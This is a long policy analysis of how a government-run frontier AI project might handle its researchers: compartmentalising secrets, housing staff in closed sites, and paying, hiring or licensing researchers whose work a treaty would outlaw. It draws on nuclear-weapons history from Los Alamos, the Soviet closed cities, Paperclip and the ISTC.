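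Dividing knowledge so that fewer people know the whole recipe lowers the chance that one of them is a spy. Los Alamos had four known spies among roughly 3,000 technical staff, a little over one in a thousand. If each employee independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 86 per cent for 2,000 people and 5 per cent for 50. Aschenbrenner thinks that thousands of people had access to the leading companies' most important secrets in 2024, while only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

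Splitting a project of 2,000 people into forty groups of 50 would limit each spy to one group's secrets, though it would not make the project less likely to contain a spy. Splitting helps most when each group's secrets are of little use without the others'. It would help less with a compact recipe for improving small models, which would be valuable by itself and known in full to the group that developed it.

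Groves regarded his need-to-know rule, or compartmentalisation, as "the very heart of security". Oppenheimer thought a laboratory solving new problems needed open discussion, so he held a weekly colloquium where scientists from every division heard about the whole project. Groves disliked the colloquium but let it continue. But Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, partly over Groves's security restrictions. In the summer of 1944 the scientists learned that their planned plutonium bomb would not work, and Oppenheimer reorganised the staff around implosion within weeks. He could hardly have moved that fast if the scientists had known only their own tasks.

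Groves's rule of strict compartmentalization would have kept much from Hall and Greenglass but less from Fuchs, because implosion was his job. Fuchs was also the source best placed to describe the design, so the rule would have limited the Soviet Union's confirmation of it more than the original leak.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how a secret recipe depends on it. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. With compartments, the recipe's developers could tell her only which data works best. She would wait longer for the answer and might miss an improvement that would be obvious to anyone who could see both the recipe and the data.

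Logging who opens which files takes little of researchers' time. Most of the burden comes from investigating alarms. If a monitoring system covered 2,000 employees, two of them spies, and flagged 80 per cent of spies and 2 per cent of innocent staff, it would flag about 40 innocent people and one or two spies. Treating every alarm as proof of guilt would soon drive good researchers away. Logs also miss what people remember or overhear. They are better for establishing afterwards what somebody took, as in Ding's case, so that the project at least knows which secrets it can no longer rely on.

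RAND's fourth security level requires staff to report relationships that might expose them to pressure, get approval before travelling abroad or publishing, and be searched when they leave secure rooms. People in sensitive posts must also take holidays, because whoever covers for them may notice something wrong. These rules slow the work mostly by making the jobs unattractive, and researchers who refuse them may leave.

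Groves and Oppenheimer settled their disagreement by letting scientists talk fairly freely inside Los Alamos while cutting the laboratory off from everyone else. This arrangement kept the research fast, but much of the burden fell on the scientists' families, who also had to live inside the fence.

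## Housing researchers in closed sites

At Los Alamos the army controlled who went in and out, what people wrote home and whom they met. The Soviet Union and China also housed their bomb designers in closed sites, and kept many of them there for far longer.

### Wartime Los Alamos

The army chose a boys' school on a mesa in New Mexico, 16 miles from the nearest town, partly because guards could easily control the entrance. The population, which was kept secret, grew from about 1,500 in January 1943 to 5,675 at the end of 1944 and some 8,200 in 1945, according to Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973), by Edith Truslow, who served there as an army officer.

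Until autumn 1944, Los Alamos residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. After that they could make trips nearby, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and army agents watched the surrounding towns, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Relatives could not visit, and employees' families had to live either on the site or more than 40 miles away. Residents had to report even a chance meeting with a friend from outside, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

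After a few letters arrived at Los Alamos opened, apparently by mistake, residents assumed that somebody was reading their mail. Groves had the matter investigated and found that nobody was, but in December 1943 he and Oppenheimer decided to introduce censorship. Residents then had to post their letters unsealed. They could not mention colleagues' names or professions, how many people lived there, or where they were beyond "New Mexico". Oppenheimer insisted that the censors cut nothing from incoming letters. The physicist Richard Feynman's wife liked to send him messages in code, and the censors made her enclose the key, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mail Censorship* (2018).

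In return, the army provided free medical care and a free school, sold meals at roughly the cost of the food, and set rent according to salary, with a ceiling of $67 a month. In 1944 officials found that utilities cost three to five times what residents were paying, but they left the charges alone because cheap housing helped them recruit and an increase would have caused unrest. In June 1944 an army doctor reported that about a fifth of the married women were pregnant. According to the Science History Institute, Groves wanted Oppenheimer to stop the baby boom, but Oppenheimer, whose own wife was pregnant, declined.

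The scientists recruited to Los Alamos had some power to refuse its conditions. Groves dropped his plan to put them in uniform after many of those Oppenheimer was trying to hire objected. The soldiers had no such choice. Many had volunteered to serve overseas and resented guarding young civilians who, unlike them, could have their families there. For a while a fence also separated the soldiers' quarters from the civilians', and Truslow thought relations between the two groups never recovered.

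The residents lived under these rules for a short time and for a purpose that most of them supported. The laboratory opened in spring 1943, the war ended in August 1945, and censorship stopped soon afterwards.

### The Soviet cities and Factory 221

The Soviet Union founded Arzamas-16, now Sarov, in 1946 around a former monastery about 400 kilometres from Moscow. About 10,000 prisoners built it, and the state then forced most of them to settle in the Far East to keep them from talking (Rindzevičiūtė 2025, *The politics of nuclear cultural heritage in a closed city*). Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the closed cities took their isolation and coded language from the prison camps. Arzamas-16 did not appear on public maps until 1990. A second weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, now Snezhinsk, had its own closed city in the Urals.

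The rules in Soviet closed towns were at first harsher than at Los Alamos. Employees gave up their passports and could leave only for reasons such as a close relative's death or urgent medical treatment. To leave, they had to submit proof and a proposed route, and they were given a cover story to use outside. The government relaxed the rules in 1954, and from 1957 residents could get long-term passes that at first let them out once a week. Anyone who came back late could lose the pass for three months. Residents also had greater privileges than at Los Alamos, according to Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*. Workers received 15 to 20 per cent more pay, and the shops had food when those elsewhere did not.

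Rindzevičiūtė found that some of the first scientists had expected to build one bomb and go home. But the work continued, and according to the Nuclear Museum, many residents of the closed cities never left. Leading scientists received flats in Moscow that they could visit. Managers later attracted young scientists by promising them a Moscow flat and the permit needed to live there, one of the best rewards for working in the closed city. Some prominent scientists left Arzamas-16 rather than lose their Moscow permits.

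China built Factory 221 from 1958 on a high grassland in Qinghai province, after moving the herders off it. Its staff worked on the country's first atomic bomb, tested in 1964, and its first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1967. For secrecy, the physicist Wang Ganchang worked on the weapons programme under a false name for 17 years, part of that time in Qinghai. In 1987 the government decided to close the factory. It moved staff and their families to other provinces and later handed the site to the local authorities, who turned it into an ordinary town.

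### What isolation achieved

The fence at Los Alamos did not stop the spies, because they were allowed through it. Theodore Hall, for example, met his Soviet contact while on leave. Soviet rules of the time, which allowed no ordinary leave, would have prevented that meeting, but American scientists who had refused to wear uniforms would hardly have accepted them. Staff were also careless inside the fence, where night patrols collected about thirty unsecured documents a week.

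The Soviet closed cities seem to have worked better, since the West had no such spies in them. But foreign spies had trouble entering any part of the Soviet Union, and the secret police frightened people in open cities too, so nobody can separate the effect of the fences from that of the police.

It is also hard to tell how much isolation helped the work itself. Los Alamos tested a bomb 27 months after it opened and Arzamas-16 took about three years, but both also had enormous budgets and urgent deadlines. The Livermore laboratory in California has designed American nuclear weapons since the 1950s with staff who live in ordinary towns, so good weapons research evidently does not require a closed town. The main benefit of isolation at Los Alamos was that it led Groves to tolerate open discussion inside.

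Dependence on the employer helped control researchers in closed cities. In Arzamas-16, the weapons laboratory, the warhead factory and a construction company employed the city's population and paid for its housing, schools and hospital. A scientist who lost the employer's favour risked the family's housing and services as well as a salary, so open threats were unnecessary. This kind of control takes little enforcement while the money lasts, but it gives residents no reason to stay loyal once the employer stops paying.

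### When the salaries stopped

A 1992 presidential directive set pay at Arzamas-16 at 14.6 times the minimum wage, but it was never carried out, according to *Government Telegram*, a Russian parliamentarian's message of June 1995 in the National Security Archive. By then the centre had received half of its authorised money for the year and could not pay May salaries, and staff were holding protest meetings.

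Conditions at Chelyabinsk-70 were as bad. In October 1996 its director, Vladimir Nechai, shot himself in his office. According to Physics Today's *Suicide and Resignation at Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs Symbolizes Plight of Scientists*, many of his staff had received no pay since June, and he had taken out bank loans to pay people. Bunn explains in *Retooling Russia's Nuclear Cities* that the loans carried high interest and the laboratories had no means of repaying them. A year later, Nilsen (1997) reported that the staff had again gone more than three months without pay and were threatening to strike.

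The guards stayed at their posts, but security suffered. Two men tried to steal uranium at Arzamas-16, according to The Moscow Times' *Security Falters in Decaying Atomic City*. Some scientists moved to the United States, Europe, the Middle East and China. The sociologist Valentin Tikhonov surveyed five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) concluded from his results that there was a high potential for a significant share of the experts to sell their services abroad.

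Despite that warning, most of the experts stayed. In early 1997 both laboratories still had about 75 per cent of their 1980s staff, although weapons design had shrunk to less than a fifth of the work. Patriotism probably kept some people there. Others had nowhere better to go, and the state still restricted the movements of anyone who knew secrets. Western governments also began paying weapons scientists to do civilian research.

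The Soviet case is a warning to planners of closed sites about how such a project ends as well as how it begins. The state had gathered thousands of people with dangerous skills in a few remote places with no other employers, so when it ran out of money, they all became poor at once. China, by contrast, closed Factory 221 while it could still afford to resettle the staff.

### Who would live at an AI site

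Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, describe how the United States might run a government-backed project to build superintelligence. They run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They want a new data centre far from any city, because several teams have provisionally concluded that existing ones could not be made secure enough. Staff would undergo detailed checks on their families and travel. The project would monitor their communications and could require them to hand over personal phones and laptops for inspection.

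Unlike Los Alamos and Arzamas-16, the site could not be secret. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its electricity use would reveal it.

Estimates of how many people would have to work under such conditions differ widely because they depend on what the site protects. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of protecting model weights, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that only small groups working directly on the frontier model would need the strictest isolation. Most staff never need to read the full weights. But a site meant to contain know-how would have to include more people, because more people know a valuable training recipe than can open the weights file. Aschenbrenner's estimates range from dozens to thousands.

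The older sites suggest that a closed town would have about three residents for each researcher. Los Alamos had some 8,200 residents and a technical staff of about 3,000 in 1945 (2.7 to one), and Snezhinsk had 46,000 residents and 16,000 laboratory employees in the mid-1990s (2.9 to one). At three to one, 50 researchers would need a settlement of 150 people, and 2,000 researchers would need a town of 6,000. The settlement would be the size of a large housing estate, but the town would also need schools, a hospital and jobs for spouses, and somebody would have to pay for these until the project ends.

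### Why AI researchers are harder to isolate

The wartime laboratory recruited mainly from universities, whereas AI researchers work for private companies that pay them very well. Subsidised rent or a 20 per cent rise would not tempt many of them. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers sent to live in rural North Dakota would go and work for a startup instead. An exclusive regime would weaken his objection, because no startup could lawfully offer frontier work. Researchers could still move to other kinds of AI work, retire early, or go to a country outside the regime. The government could try to stop them from leaving, but that would raise questions of human rights law.

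Many of the researchers are foreign. A senior researcher at one leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of its research staff were born abroad. Harris and Harris fear that the Chinese government could pressure researchers through their relatives in China. A closed site would make it harder for a foreign agent to meet such a researcher, but it would not protect the relatives. Barring researchers from contacting their relatives would be cruel and would probably drive away people the project needs.

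The physical reason for gathering people in one place is weaker too. Los Alamos staff had to be where the plutonium and explosives were. AI researchers use chips that may be a thousand miles away, and companies spread those chips over many sites. A government could therefore build a closed office near a pleasant city and connect it to a remote data centre, but the connection would be a weak point. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between data centres in different states would be too vulnerable even on dedicated cables.

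A slow connection would protect the weights better than the know-how. At one million bits a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take about three months, long enough for somebody to notice, while sending a ten-page description of a training method would take less than a second.

### What a closed site could still do

The clearest gain would be control over devices. When Russian Life (2020) described Sarov, staff at the city's weapons institute could not bring any communication or recording device to work. A similar rule, combined with searches at the door and computers that cannot reach the internet, would have stopped Linwei Ding from uploading Google's files to a personal account. It would also make it much harder to plant a recorder like the one found at OpenAI. These measures don't require anyone to live on the site, so a guarded office would provide most of this benefit at much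 lower cost.

Living on site would mainly reduce casual leaks. Harris and Harris recall hearing about companies' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with friends in Silicon Valley. People who live together, go to the same parties and have worked at the same companies talk about their work, often without meaning any harm. Moving a few hundred researchers away from that social circle would prevent much of this talk. The researchers would still discuss their work with one another, as Los Alamos was meant to allow.

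A closed site would protect only what the project discovered after recruits arrived, because the colleagues they left behind would still know the earlier methods. If a company had 1,000 people who understood its methods and the project hired 300 of them, the other 700 would still be outside. The site also would not slow down outside teams looking for the same discoveries. Even after months of isolation, a researcher could leak an important discovery during one home visit. Current and former researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight might make training ten times more efficient.

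Because most compact recipes probably stay secret for only months, the project would not need to keep people for life, as the Soviet cities often did. It could offer fixed tours of a year or two, followed by six months of less sensitive work before researchers leave. By then outsiders would have found many of the recipes. Skill in managing very large training runs goes out of date more slowly, and researchers would take it to their next job.

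## Detaining, hiring or paying scientists whose programme has ended

The sanctioned project could not employ everyone who knows how to train a frontier model, and using that skill anywhere else would be illegal. Those left out would be in much the same position as weapons scientists whose government has lost a war, collapsed or given up its programme. States have dealt with such people in very different ways since 1945.

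### Germany's scientists after the war

The American army's Alsos mission followed Allied troops through Europe, looking for German atomic scientists, papers and uranium. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The mission carried on, partly because another country might want the scientists. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* recounts that American and British forces took some of the scientists from areas already promised to France and the Soviet Union, and bombed a uranium plant in the future Soviet zone.

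Britain held ten of the leading German nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, without charge at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946, and hid microphones in the rooms. When the news of Hiroshima came on 6 August, Heisenberg at first did not believe it, and his estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed was far too high. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture that explained the weapon roughly correctly. Detention kept the ten away from other employers, but it could not stop them from working out the physics of the bomb once they knew that one had been built.

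The ten scientists went home to the western zones, where the Allies restricted nuclear research, and several went on to run important institutes. In 1957 six of them signed a public declaration refusing to work on nuclear weapons for West Germany. Good careers at home probably did more to keep them out of weapons work than their six months of detention.

The United States hired on a much larger scale. Under Operation Paperclip it brought over about 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians, most famously the rocket designer Wernher von Braun. President Truman's rules excluded active Nazis, but officers rewrote some files so that people they wanted could pass. Pay was modest at first. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) quotes a wife who scolded her husband for accepting $6 a day in America when they would live better "even in Russia". The recruits stayed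 because the work was interesting and they could eventually become citizens. Paperclip gave the United States their skills and denied them to the Soviet Union, but it also sheltered some people who had used slave labour.

### Removal to the Soviet Union

Soviet teams had been collecting scientists since May 1945. Some went willingly. Nikolaus Riehl, who had run uranium production for a German company, agreed to a few days of discussions in Berlin with two Soviet physicists in colonels' uniforms, and did not get home for ten years. Others had no choice. One night in October 1946, in Operation Osoaviakhim, soldiers surrounded houses that officials had marked in advance, told the owners to pack, and put them on trains. They took more than 2,000 specialists, many of them rocket and aircraft engineers, and about 4,000 relatives.

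Some of the Germans tried to avoid learning too much. When the security chief Lavrenty Beria told the physicist Manfred von Ardenne to build an atomic bomb, von Ardenne reasoned that anyone who did so would never see Germany again, and persuaded Beria to let him enrich uranium instead. Scientists at a laboratory in Obninsk had signed two-year contracts, but in 1948 the authorities put up a fence and kept them on after the contracts ran out. Two of the scientists declared a strike, and one of them received 25 years in a labour camp.

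Coerced German scientists still did useful work. Riehl's group made the uranium metal for the first Soviet reactors, and he received one of the state's highest honours. Oleynikov credits German resources with saving the Soviet programme up to five years, but that figure covers uranium, instruments and factory equipment as well as people. According to a CIA assessment published by the National Security Archive, the Germans' work also freed Soviet scientists to concentrate on weapons design, which the Germans never saw.

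### Zippe's centrifuge

Moscow waited for the German scientists' knowledge to become outdated before letting them leave. In autumn 1952 it took those at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, off all classified work and allowed them to publish for the first time, according to a CIA appraisal. Most had returned home by early 1955. This cooling-off period failed with Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist.

Zippe came to Sukhumi from a prisoner-of-war camp in 1946 and ran experiments on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium needed for a bomb from the heavier kind. The Manhattan Project had dropped the idea in 1944 because its machines kept breaking. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Zippe's Centrifuges* that Zippe's group solved the problem with three changes. The cylinder spun on the tip of a needle, loose bearings let it settle around its own centre of mass, and an electromagnetic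 field drove it, as in an electric motor. According to Wellerstein, the historian R. Scott Kemp found that engineers had known nearly all the necessary techniques since about 1900.

The Soviet authorities moved Zippe to Leningrad in 1952, then kept him in a transition camp in Kiev for two years and freed him in 1956. He had to leave his notes behind, but "I had it in my head," he recalled in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. At a conference in Amsterdam in 1957, he discovered that Western researchers were far behind.

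The US Atomic Energy Commission hired Zippe to rebuild the centrifuge at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. It then paid Union Carbide to develop the design further. National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports that a team of at most 15 people mastered the centrifuge in 15 months and linked several together. Zippe was invited to join the secret American programme and change his citizenship, but the offer reminded him of his Soviet years. He turned it down and went back to Europe to develop the centrifuge commercially.

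Zippe's knowledge was still current after two years in a camp because nobody in the West had been working along the same lines in the meantime. A Soviet centrifuge engineer later accused him of stealing the credit, but Oleynikov reports that the Soviet Union did not contest Zippe's patent because that would have revealed that it had better technology. A sanctioned project might be reluctant to sue a former employee for the same reason.

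A less expert former prisoner, apparently a skilled machinist, had returned before Zippe and in 1955 gave the CIA a diagram of a centrifuge from Sukhumi. He also passed on a colleague's opinion that it would never work on an industrial scale, and the Americans learned why this was wrong only from Zippe.

Washington asked West Germany to classify its centrifuge research in 1960, but the main ideas had already spread. Kemp counts at least twenty countries that have since built or acquired the technology, and A. Q. Khan stole a later European version for Pakistan. Union Carbide estimated in 1964 that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to produce weapons-grade uranium by centrifuge, but that some technical knowledge of American work would cut this to five.

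### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, between 30,000 and 75,000 people had worked on its weapons of mass destruction, according to a summary by the US Office of Justice Programs (2001). The West could not hire them all and had no right to detain them. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which opened in March 1994. Scientists proposed civilian projects, the member governments chose which to fund, and the centre made tax-free payments directly to the participants so that their institutes could not divert the money.

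Project work paid $20 to $22 a day. A mid-level researcher in Russia earned about $100 a month, according to the US National Academies, so five days of project work brought in about a month's salary.

ISTC's *Annual Report 2014* lists 2,807 projects worth $881 million since 1994, with 60,000 Russian participants. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) puts the total for all countries at about 74,000 participants by 2012. That averages only about $12,000 per participant over two decades, including equipment.

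It is hard to establish whether this kept anyone from working for a hostile state, because nobody knows who would otherwise have gone. The best evidence is a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes, in which about a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state (Ball and Gerber, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005). According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's report of a lecture by Ball, 12 per cent of the scientists who had received Western grants would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

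Ball concluded that "the programs work". The difference is large, but funders chose whom to pay, and scientists good enough to win Western grants probably had better prospects at home anyway. The group without grants combined failed applicants with people who had never applied. Comparing recipients only with failed applicants would have been a fairer test. Russia's atomic ministry also kept the survey team out of its institutes, so the survey missed the nuclear weapons designers. And it measured only what scientists said they would consider, and considering a job in Iran is far from moving there.

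Few confirmed cases of scientists defecting to countries of concern are public. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, about 300 former staff of the Soviet biological weapons organisation had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but officials did not know how many had gone to those countries. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of one of the organisation's institutes, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

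A scientist can also pass on skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that the danger had shifted from emigration to the training of foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A payment scheme that tracks only departures would miss teaching of this kind.

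The grants paid for only part of a scientist's time, and most recipients kept their jobs at weapons institutes, as American auditors pointed out in 1995. Congressional investigators later concluded that the money had helped those institutes recruit younger scientists and keep people who might have left for the West, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*. Some institutes that received American aid were working on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, examined projects involving about 6,450 scientists in a parallel US Energy Department programme and found that more than half claimed no weapons experience.

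Russia announced its withdrawal from the ISTC in August 2010. Its ambassador in Washington, Sergei Kislyak, said that "the mission has been accomplished". Oil money had revived the state budget, and Russia no longer wanted to appear dependent on foreign aid. The last Russian projects ended in December 2014, the withdrawal took effect in mid-2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. As the host government, Russia could end the scheme on its territory when it no longer wanted it, and foreign funders then lost regular contact with the scientists they had been paying.

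### Iraq and Libya

The United States tried the same approach on a smaller scale after it invaded Iraq in 2003. In 2004 the State Department opened a centre in Baghdad, with about $2 million in initial funding, to pay stipends to former weapons scientists and find them civilian work. Growing violence made the work difficult, and many educated Iraqis fled. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge project, had already shown how easily know-how can be preserved after a programme ends. He had kept drawings and centrifuge parts buried in his garden since the early 1990s, and in 2003 he handed them to the Americans and moved to the United States.

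Libya was an easier case because its government gave up its weapons programmes voluntarily in December 2003, had few specialists and kept control of them. The United States and Britain helped to move scientists into fields such as water desalination. Neither redirection programme was large enough to show whether stipends work, but the contrast suggests that redirecting scientists is easier when their own government wants the weapons programme to end and can keep order while it does.

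### Killing scientists

Some states have treated scientists as targets. In December 1944 an American agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol and, by most accounts, orders to shoot him if the talk suggested that Germany was close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing to suggest this, and Heisenberg's project was years from success, but Berg could have killed him over a misunderstood remark.

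Between 2010 and 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, and Iran blamed Israel. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work, died in an ambush in November 2020, and Israeli strikes killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025.

The killings before 2025 did not stop the visible part of the programme. Iran had more centrifuges installed at the end of 2012 than at the start of 2010, and within weeks of Fakhrizadeh's death its parliament ordered higher enrichment. The killings may have slowed secret design work or frightened off recruits, but outsiders cannot measure that. In 2025 Israel killed scientists and bombed Iran's nuclear plants in the same days, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

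Outside war, human rights law allows a state to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat, and knowing how to enrich uranium is not such a threat. In war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the International Committee of the Red Cross does not generally count weapons research as direct participation. Supporters of killing nuclear scientists argue that a few deaths may prevent a nuclear war, but the decision rests on secret intelligence that no court has tested, and the attacks also kill relatives and passers-by. The case for killing AI researchers would be weaker still. Many know much the same things, so killing a few would remove little know-how. It would also give the rest a strong reason to flee to a rival state or hide what they know.

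### Paying or absorbing 5,000 AI researchers

Suppose that 5,000 people with frontier skills lost their work. This is at the low end of the range given by Scher and colleagues, who think thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. The first difficulty is their old pay. Advertised salaries for research jobs at the leading American companies are often several hundred thousand dollars, excluding shares, and a few people earn far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The table uses an average of $1 million a year, including shares, a round guess for 2026.

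| Payment | Per person each year | Cost for 5,000 people each year |
|---|---|---|
| modest stipend | $200,000 | $1 billion |
| half of former pay | $500,000 | $2.5 billion |
| all of former pay | $1 million | $5 billion |
| matching a rival's best offer | $10 million | $50 billion |

Even the modest stipend would cost more in one year than the ISTC spent on projects in twenty years. A large government that thinks the danger is serious could still afford the first three rows, but not the last. That matters because a rival state does not need 5,000 people and could hire twenty for $200 million a year.

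Stipends are therefore better at deterring scientists who would sell their skills out of need than those who would do so out of ambition. The Russian grants paid several times a scientist's ordinary daily wage, and the recipients were poor. Most AI researchers would be financially comfortable, and many would be angry that the law had ended their careers and wiped out much of the value of their shares. But the regime would also reduce what they could earn elsewhere, since no lawful employer could use their frontier skills. A stipend would have to compete with ordinary software jobs, and $200,000 on top of such a job's salary might be attractive.

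If the Russian survey applied to them, which is doubtful, about 1,250 of the 5,000 would consider working for a rival, and payments would cut that to about 600. Halving the pool would make a rival's recruiting slower and easier to notice, but the rival would still have enough candidates.

Absorbing everyone into the sanctioned project would cost about as much as full compensation, and the government would get some work in return. It would also satisfy people who care more about interesting problems than about money, as Operation Paperclip did. But it would give 5,000 people the chance to learn new secrets, and the project's security depends on few people knowing each one. At the rate of spying at Los Alamos, about one in a thousand, about five of them would be spies. A closed town for them and their families would have some 15,000 residents.

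A mixture of hiring and stipends looks better. The project could hire perhaps 1,000 people, chosen for how recent and rare their knowledge is rather than for talent alone. Their full pay would cost $1 billion a year, and stipends of $200,000 for the other 4,000 would add $800 million. Some of those 4,000 could test models or inspect data centres, jobs that need their expertise but not the project's newest methods. Von Ardenne similarly chose to work on enrichment instead of bomb design.

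It is harder to decide what the remaining people should do for their pay. If they work on medical or scientific AI, they stay content and employable, but they also keep in practice, as staff at the Russian weapons institutes did on Western grants. If they do nothing technical, their skills decay, and boredom may push some towards the rival's offer. For most people, keeping in practice seems the smaller risk, because skill with very large training runs fades without large clusters to practise on, whatever else they work on. The exceptions are people like Zippe, who know a method that nobody outside is looking for. A fixed cooling-off period would not protect such a method, so the project would do best to keep them on, at whatever salary that takes.

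## Setting up a registry and licences for AI researchers

A government that wants to hire 1,000 researchers and pay stipends to 4,000 more must know who they are and when they change jobs. It could keep a register of people with relevant knowledge and issue licences for work that the law otherwise forbids. Licences would suit the sanctioned project's staff and anyone else doing controlled research, and the register would cover the remaining people who have this knowledge. The two need different rules because people keep their knowledge even after the government withdraws a licence.

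### Article IX of the MIRI draft

The most detailed plan for keeping track of researchers is Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty, which accompanies the draft's limits on research. Scher and colleagues would have each member state assign a national agency to stay in contact with people and organisations working near the restricted fields and tell them where the limits lie. The agency would also impose penalties severe enough to deter violations, and run a secure channel through which anyone who came across a forbidden method by accident could report it without spreading it.

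The treaty's Research Controls division would verify the result. It could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it, monitor their employment status, and keep auditors inside selected organisations, such as companies that used to develop AI. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and representatives of the researcher's government could attend to prevent misconduct.

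An earlier version of the treaty text gave the interviews to an international agency and required monitoring of researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs. The later version requires monitoring only of employment status. This is much less intrusive, since an agency can learn about jobs from tax and payroll records but can follow movements only through phones, border records or regular reporting. However, a researcher could resign, say that he had retired, and fly to a country outside the treaty, and monitoring his employment status would not reveal the move.

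Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists, as a precedent for monitoring employment. Tens of thousands of those scientists gave the centre their names and described their work because they wanted the money. A government that paid stipends only to people on its register would give researchers the same reason to identify themselves, and it would notice when somebody stopped collecting. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) likewise expects that an agreement would make high-risk organisations and researchers declare themselves to the inspectors.

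Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors, as a precedent for the auditors. Two people can get to know a reactor, but they could not read all the code and messages that a research company of several thousand people produces. Auditors would therefore need many more staff, or software to do the reading.

### Twenty years in prison

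Article IX leaves the size of the penalties to each state. Scher and colleagues mention the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

An American bill, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Sanders of Vermont and Congressman Casar of Texas, has more definite terms. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares these to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. After that, any company that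 builds or sells such systems would need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Neither account mentions a licence for individual researchers.

Researchers could still go to prison under the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. One trait is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models can do. On that reading, engineers at the leading companies would risk prosecution for doing their current jobs. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill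 to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that some employees of AI companies endorsed it but that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

A register would make a law like this fairer and easier to enforce. If the agency had told a researcher in writing that a method was restricted, the researcher could hardly claim ignorance, while someone who had never been told would have a better defence. Regular contact with researchers would also raise the chance of catching offenders, and criminologists generally find that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than long sentences do.

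Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If 5,000 people had been doing the work and their number fell in proportion to effort, 50 to 500 would carry on. They would be the most determined, or those with a government behind them, so a register that relied on their cooperation would be least accurate about the people it most needed to cover.

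### Licensing engineers like doctors

Lawyers have proposed licences for individual AI engineers for a different reason. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, points to the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the Covid-19 pandemic, some within four weeks. Studies found basic errors in how the tools were trained and tested, and judged none of them ready for real patients. Sharma proposes holding AI engineers to professional standards like those of doctors, lawyers and accountants. According to Fordham, a witness mentioned the idea at a Senate subcommittee hearing. An article in Lawfare lists what such a profession would need: degrees from accredited universities, a mandatory licence to practise, independent bodies that write codes of conduct, and suspension or loss of the licence for breaking them.

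These licences would protect the public from incompetent engineers, but the main concern under an exclusive regime is what competent engineers might do. The scheme would still be partly useful, because an engineer who could lose a licence has a reason to refuse an illegal project. The Law Gazette observes that the legal profession encourages even its most junior members to question their superiors. It also suggests learning how to decide whom to regulate from British financial services, where people have many different job titles and backgrounds. Regulators there deal with this by attaching approval to particular functions within a firm.

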